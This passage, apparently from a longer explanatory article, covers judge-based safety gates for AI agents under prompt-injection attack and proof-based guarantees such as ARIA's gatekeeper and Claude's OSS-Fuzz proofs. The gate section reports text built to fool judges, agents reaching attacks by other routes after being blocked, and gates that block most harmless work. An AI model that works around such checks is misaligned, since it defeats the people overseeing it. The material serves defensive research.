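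With a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything, because half of the 35 violations was too small a sample to set a threshold. With a target of 10%, a gate using the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier already used in production, missed 46% of violations and blocked 10% of ordinary requests.

The judges did much better on a set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled. A judge with 7 billion parameters (7B) missed 6% of the violations in that set and blocked 3% of the harmless calls. The judges may have done worse on AgentDojo because its instructions came without context, and an instruction can be harmless when it comes from the user but a violation when it comes from anyone else.

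Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions, where the instruction for one came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted text. The 7B judge rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3B judge did so in only 15 and scored both versions equally in the other 108.

Text written to mislead the judges also raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 by 20 to 60 percentage points. The cap and revocation rules don't have this weakness because they don't use a judge.

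Ray then put gates in front of a working agent, a small 7B model, and ran it on AgentDojo tasks while it was under attack:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 70 | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 50 | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The 3B gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In 560 runs on office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the 3B gate cut the agent's completion rate on those tasks from 26% to 16%. The 7B gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

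### Blocking changes what the agent does next

An agent may try something else when a gate blocks its action. When Ray repeated 389 of the runs, the 3B gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but another five succeeded only with the gate in place. The 7B gate stopped 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only with it in place.

Ray takes the extra attacks as proof that blocking can lead an agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of the extra attacks may be noise, because two runs of the same 389 tasks without any gate produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second.

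The problem would exist even if those five attacks were not real, as a simple example shows. Suppose two agents, A and B, each take two actions. Without a gate they behave identically, and one in ten of their first actions is a violation while their second actions are always harmless. The judge gives every action the same score, so a gate that must catch every violation has to block every first action. After a block, A's second action is still harmless, but B's is a violation half the time.

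The gate can let A's second action through, so it blocks 0.9 harmless actions per run on average. For B, it has to block the second action as well, which raises the average to 1.4. Records of the two agents running without a gate look the same, and so do the judge's scores, so a developer cannot determine from any analysis of those records which average to expect.

Developers therefore have to test a judge-based gate with the agent running behind it. They can also improve the gate by having it use scores from earlier steps. In another two-step example, which Ray solved exactly, a fixed threshold blocked 1.14 harmless actions per run to keep the risk at 5%, while a gate that used earlier scores blocked 0.55.

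The cap rule's guarantee still holds when the agent reacts to a block, because the induction covers every sequence of proposals, including those the agent makes after a block. A shield for a learned policy likewise has to hold against every possible next move.

### Asking for a proof first

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for extending that kind of guarantee to much broader rules. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

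The cap rule is a tiny example, with the counters and the clock as its world model, the cap as its specification, and the induction as its proof. Dalrymple and colleagues have harder specifications in mind, such as never taking an action that harms a person. They use "safety" for any important requirement, not only for safety properties in Schneider's sense. They also accept weaker guarantees than a full proof, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as computing time increases.

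They argue that testing can't provide this assurance. For example, ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to build such a system, which Dalrymple (2024) called a gatekeeper in *Safeguarded AI*. AI models would help experts write the world model and specification. They would also search for proofs and train the agent into a form that is easier to verify formally. People would audit the world model and specification, and a formally verified proof checker would check each proof.

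One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires that the AI have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The agent would enter service only if the proof passed. Dalrymple suggested electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials as early uses.

In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath proposes checking proofs at every step of a running system with many parts. Each part has an invariant, a law that limits how it may change in one step, and a vote on each proposed change. A joint step goes ahead only if every part agrees and the step meets the conditions they share. For example, if one agent makes payments and another keeps the accounts, the shared condition could be that the new total is within the cap and appears in the accounts. The pair can then act as a single part of a larger group.

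The paper's main theorem, checked in the proof language Lean, is that if every part and every group meets its own obligations, the whole system meets its overall specification. The paper also calls for a second specification, listing what the system must be able to do, because a system that refuses every task would satisfy a list of prohibitions. Even adding this second specification doesn't guarantee that a payment eventually gets its confirmation, and the paper treats such progress as a separate obligation.

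The theorem applies to a mathematical model. The network of communicating proof checkers is still a proposal, and its builders would have to prove that the real software and its effects on the outside world match the model.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that these plans fail at the world model. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has an exact symbolic description of physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, and nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

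Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. Such a proof would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Even with a finished proof, the buyer would have to establish that their machine matches the one described in the proof.

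One objection to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* was that some proposals ask for much less, such as a machine that can't make certain known pathogens. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the framework, argues more generally that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may support a valid proof without predicting the temperature. The reply suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could let it into a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a whole body.

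This is a good answer to the demand for exact simulation, but by the reply's own account, the virus check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. These are false blocks again, this time from a conservative model instead of a fallible judge. The braking threshold for ice had the same drawback on dry roads. The virus check also covers only infection, whereas Dickson was concerned about other ways DNA could cause harm too.

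The reply adds that the verifier could look only a few steps ahead, provided that a trusted backup can still recover the system, and that a monitor could switch to the backup when observations stop matching the model. Both defences are forms of run-time assurance and share its limits. To identify the right machine, the reply suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

It also concedes that the framework is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. The assistant's private-data rule has the same difficulty. A proof could show that the gate always calls the judge, but not that the judge recognises private data.

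### ARIA changes course

In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing teams for the machine-learning part of its programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead work on better tools for writing and checking proofs.

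In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis from May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million to this work. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says it also changed because countries had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its plans include monitors that check whether observations still fit the world model.

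Better AI models make proofs easier to find, but they don't resolve Dickson's objection about describing the world. The objection applies less to cybersecurity, where much of what engineers need to describe is software. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

Hatfield-Dodds, another critic of the proof-based proposals, supports using AI to write verified software but says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". A verified firewall could keep a human or AI attacker out of a power station's network, but it would not control what an agent does with access the operators have given it.

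## OSS-Fuzz: runtime checks turned into proofs

Most software is not formally verified because proofs take too much work to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked on the project with Theorem, a formal methods company, and they started from the libraries' existing tests.

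The tests come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a short program that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library, for instance as a document to read. A fuzzer generates the bytes semi-randomly, keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code, changes them slightly and tries again. Runtime checks stop the program if it uses memory it shouldn't or if one of the developers' assertions fails. Developers usually leave the memory checks out of the version they ship because the checks slow it down.

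### Every input under 64 MB

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's task was to replace this sampling with a proof that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

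Some bugs appear only when the input is long. Suppose a program reserves 200 bytes of memory for every byte of input and stores the total as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. An input of 21,474,836 bytes needs 4,294,967,200 bytes, which just fits. With one more byte, the total passes the limit and wraps round to 104. The program then reserves 104 bytes and writes far beyond them. Fuzzers mostly use short inputs, which run faster, so they could run for years without finding this bug. Nobody could complete a proof for this program, because it would have to show that the total fits for every input length under 64 MB.

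Claude wrote its proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant in which a small central program, the kernel, checks every step. The project took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points. Smith (2026) reports a total of 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or about 33 per instruction.

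Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One bug let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, an XML parsing library. Some of the 239 proofs therefore apply to repaired code rather than the code people were using. The count of 239 also isn't a success rate, because it leaves out the entry points that Claude could not prove.

### Planted bugs

Developers can compare the two methods by planting bugs in a program and counting how many each misses. If random testing misses five of seven planted bugs, the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the share it misses runs from 29% to 96%, even if the planted bugs resemble real ones.

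The sample size matters less for proof. If a planted bug makes the program crash on some input under 64 MB, the theorem about that program is false, and a sound checker won't accept a proof of it. We should therefore expect proof to catch every planted bug, whether there are seven or 700, if each causes a failure that the theorem rules out.

A failed proof is harder to interpret than a crash. Claude may fail to find a proof because the program has a bug or because the proof is too difficult. A crashing input found by a fuzzer shows that the program has a bug, and the developer can use the input to locate it.

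Neither method would find a bug that doesn't cause a crash or a failed assertion. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of the software, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The theorem holds for a payment program that sends $300 to the wrong account and exits normally, and for a program that ignores its input and exits immediately.

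### What a proof costs

The usual comparison is with seL4, an operating-system kernel that people proved correct by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that proof at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. A line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so Claude's OSS-Fuzz proofs were much longer for the amount of code. They also established less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does what its specification requires.

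A proof's length matters little if nobody has to read it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing proofs is a good job for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The B developments for metro controllers lacked this safeguard for several hundred of their mathematical rules, which only people had checked.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) gives a closer comparison of human and machine proof effort. Human experts had taken several months to prove one stage of a compiler correct, in 5,300 lines. Claude proved a related stage in about 96 hours, in 7,800 lines, with human guidance but without a human writing any of the proof. It used the experts' proof as a template, so part of the time saved was due to their earlier work.

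Engineers at category.xyz spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. They now think AI agents could do more than 95% of that proof. They have not measured this, but their estimate agrees with Paraskevopoulou's result.

### One simulated computer

The OSS-Fuzz theorems apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux, running one single-threaded program. Most laptops and phones have other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The model also leaves out hardware faults and any libraries the program loads while it runs.

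A single-threaded model can't reveal errors that arise when two threads share data. Suppose a total is 750, and one thread adds 100 while another adds 50. If both read 750 before either writes its result, the total ends up as 850 or 800 instead of 900, even though each thread works correctly on its own.

Other projects have relaxed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete program on the x86 processors common in PCs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents proved that xv6, a small teaching operating system, does not crash on a modelled RISC-V system with shared memory. The proof doesn't yet show that every process keeps making progress, so it doesn't rule out the operating system stalling forever.

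Google's researchers also proved properties other than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, as compiled for ARM processors. One property is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Both pieces of software already had a detailed account of what they should do, which many programs lack.

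### The specification problem

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs, but say that the bottleneck is now writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions. Their argument is sound, although they work for a company that sells verification and so have an interest in the remaining work being hard.

For example, an engineer might specify a sorting program by requiring that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof checker can't detect the omission, because the proof that the empty-list program meets the original requirement is valid.

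Mathematics gives a rough idea of how often this goes wrong. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that of 290 machine-checked files accompanying AI-written papers from OpenAI, about 38 (13%) did not state the theorem claimed in the paper. The rate for software specifications may be higher or lower, but this figure is a reason to read the theorem even when a computer has checked the proof.

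The model of the computer can be wrong as well. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the operating system and another in the RISC-V model that the proofs relied on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime system of Lean, the language of the proof. The proof had assumed that the runtime system was correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

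One approach is to derive specifications from existing tests or code. Anthropic and Theorem used the fuzz tests, since the developers had already decided which failures to look for. Theorem's *lf-lean* generates a specification from source code, so that a translation into another language must match the original. Nobody has to write down everything the program does, but any mistake in the original becomes a requirement for the translation.

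Another reply is to test the models against the real software. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. The agents ran each copy and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs about the copy. Anthropic's project took a similar approach to an interpreter for part of Python. Claude proved that the interpreter matched a formal account of Python, and the team then compared it with the real Python on 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and OpenNET describes the roughly 850 disagreements as known edge cases.

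Tests can also exercise the finished program. *Keel* (2026) describes a proved checker for code that users load into the Linux kernel. Its developers ran 64 million altered certificates through Keel and another checker. The fuzzing found five bugs in the other checker and no crashes or memory errors in Keel. This result supports the proof's assumptions, such as the correctness of the C compiler.

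These replies make it more likely that someone will notice a wrong model. They help less when a specification leaves out something nobody thought of, because the tests will probably leave it out too.

### One contract, executed or proved

The choice between a check and a proof can come late in development if both use the same specification. SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof, lets programmers attach contracts to their code. The spending cap from the AI assistant's payment rules could look like this:

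```
procedure Add (Total  : in out Unsigned_32;
               Amount : in     Unsigned_32)
  with Pre  => Total <= 1000
               and then Amount <= 1000 - Total,
       Post => Total = Total'Old + Amount;
```

"Pre" and "Post" are the precondition and postcondition, and "Total'Old" is the total before the call.

If the programmer compiles with contracts enabled, the program checks the precondition before each call and the postcondition after it. If the total is 750, a call to add 300 fails the precondition because only 250 remains, and the program raises an exception. The SPARK prover uses the same two lines without running the program. It tries to prove that every call in the code it analyses satisfies the precondition, and that the procedure then always satisfies the postcondition.

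Some contracts are much easier to prove than to execute. Suppose a contract requires that no two of a million accounts have the same number. A simple check would compare about 500 billion pairs at every call, while a proof only has to show once that each operation preserves the property.

Engineers can also combine the two methods in one program. If a proved procedure has callers written in C, the prover can't check that those callers satisfy its precondition, so the programmer can leave the runtime check for it switched on. Similarly, SPARK lets programmers state assumptions that the prover takes as true and the running program can test.

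### Keeping or removing a proved check

Once engineers have proved that a check can never fail, they may want to remove it. The Ariane engineers left three conversions unprotected partly to save processor time, and a proof would have been a better reason. But a proof's assumptions can be false, and a check kept in the product may detect this.

Hardware faults are one example. Suppose a stray particle flips one bit of the stored total, 750. If the bit is worth 4,096, the total becomes 4,846 and the next call fails its precondition. If the bit is worth 4, the total becomes 746, the precondition still holds, and the user can spend $4 too much. The check would detect 23 of the 32 possible single-bit flips. The coded processor on the Paris Métro would detect all of them, because it tests how numbers are stored rather than whether their values look reasonable.

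The compiler may also remove such a check automatically if it can prove that the condition always holds. That proof assumes that memory keeps its contents, so engineers who rely on a check to detect hardware faults have to confirm that it is still in the compiled program.

A check that stays in the program takes time to run and adds a code path that may itself be faulty. On flight 501, the exception made both inertial units shut down. Refusing a payment is a safe response for the spending cap, so that check can do only limited harm. In a flight controller with no backup, raising an exception after a harmless bit flip could be worse than carrying on.

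The extra path also complicates certification. Level A testing of airliner software must make every decision come out both true and false. If a proof is right, no ordinary input makes the check fail, so the applicant has to inject a fault or justify the gap in test coverage.

Runtime checks are most worth keeping at the boundary of the proved code, where values arrive from sensors or unproved callers. Deep inside the proved code, checking a condition that has already been proved is mostly a weak test of the hardware. In either place, engineers need to know what the program will do when a check fails.

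### What is left for the certifier

DO-333 requires a sound method and justified assumptions, whoever writes the proof. But the applicant should not have to show that Claude is reliable if an approved checker has examined every step, by the same reasoning EASA already accepts for some ground tools.

Someone would still need to approve the checker and everything it relies on. For one machine-checked project, the Ethereum Foundation lists these as the tools that translate code into the prover's language, the statements of the theorems, and any axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. A single false axiom could make every result worthless. In Google's work on Signal, the agents' 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. A reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need about six and a half weeks to read the trusted lines and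 more than 30 years to read the proof.

An OSS-Fuzz theorem would replace few of the tests that aviation requires. It resembles the analysis that Airbus uses to rule out runtime errors, and Airbus doesn't treat that analysis as an alternative to testing. To replace tests of what a function does, the applicant needs a proof that the function meets its requirements.

Proofs that take little effort to produce would help most when software changes, which worried the regulator at Darlington. If AI agents can repair the proofs in days, developers can verify each new version, and the certifier can concentrate on changes to the specification and assumptions.

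For the earlier assessor with four doubts of 2% each, removing the doubts about the proof tool and the compiled program would raise the chance of fault-free software only from 0.92 to 0.96. To raise it further, engineers would need better evidence about the specification and the conditions in service. Proofs that take little effort can help a little with the specification, because engineers can prove many more statements that ought to follow from it. If one turns out to be false, they have found a mistake before relying on the specification.
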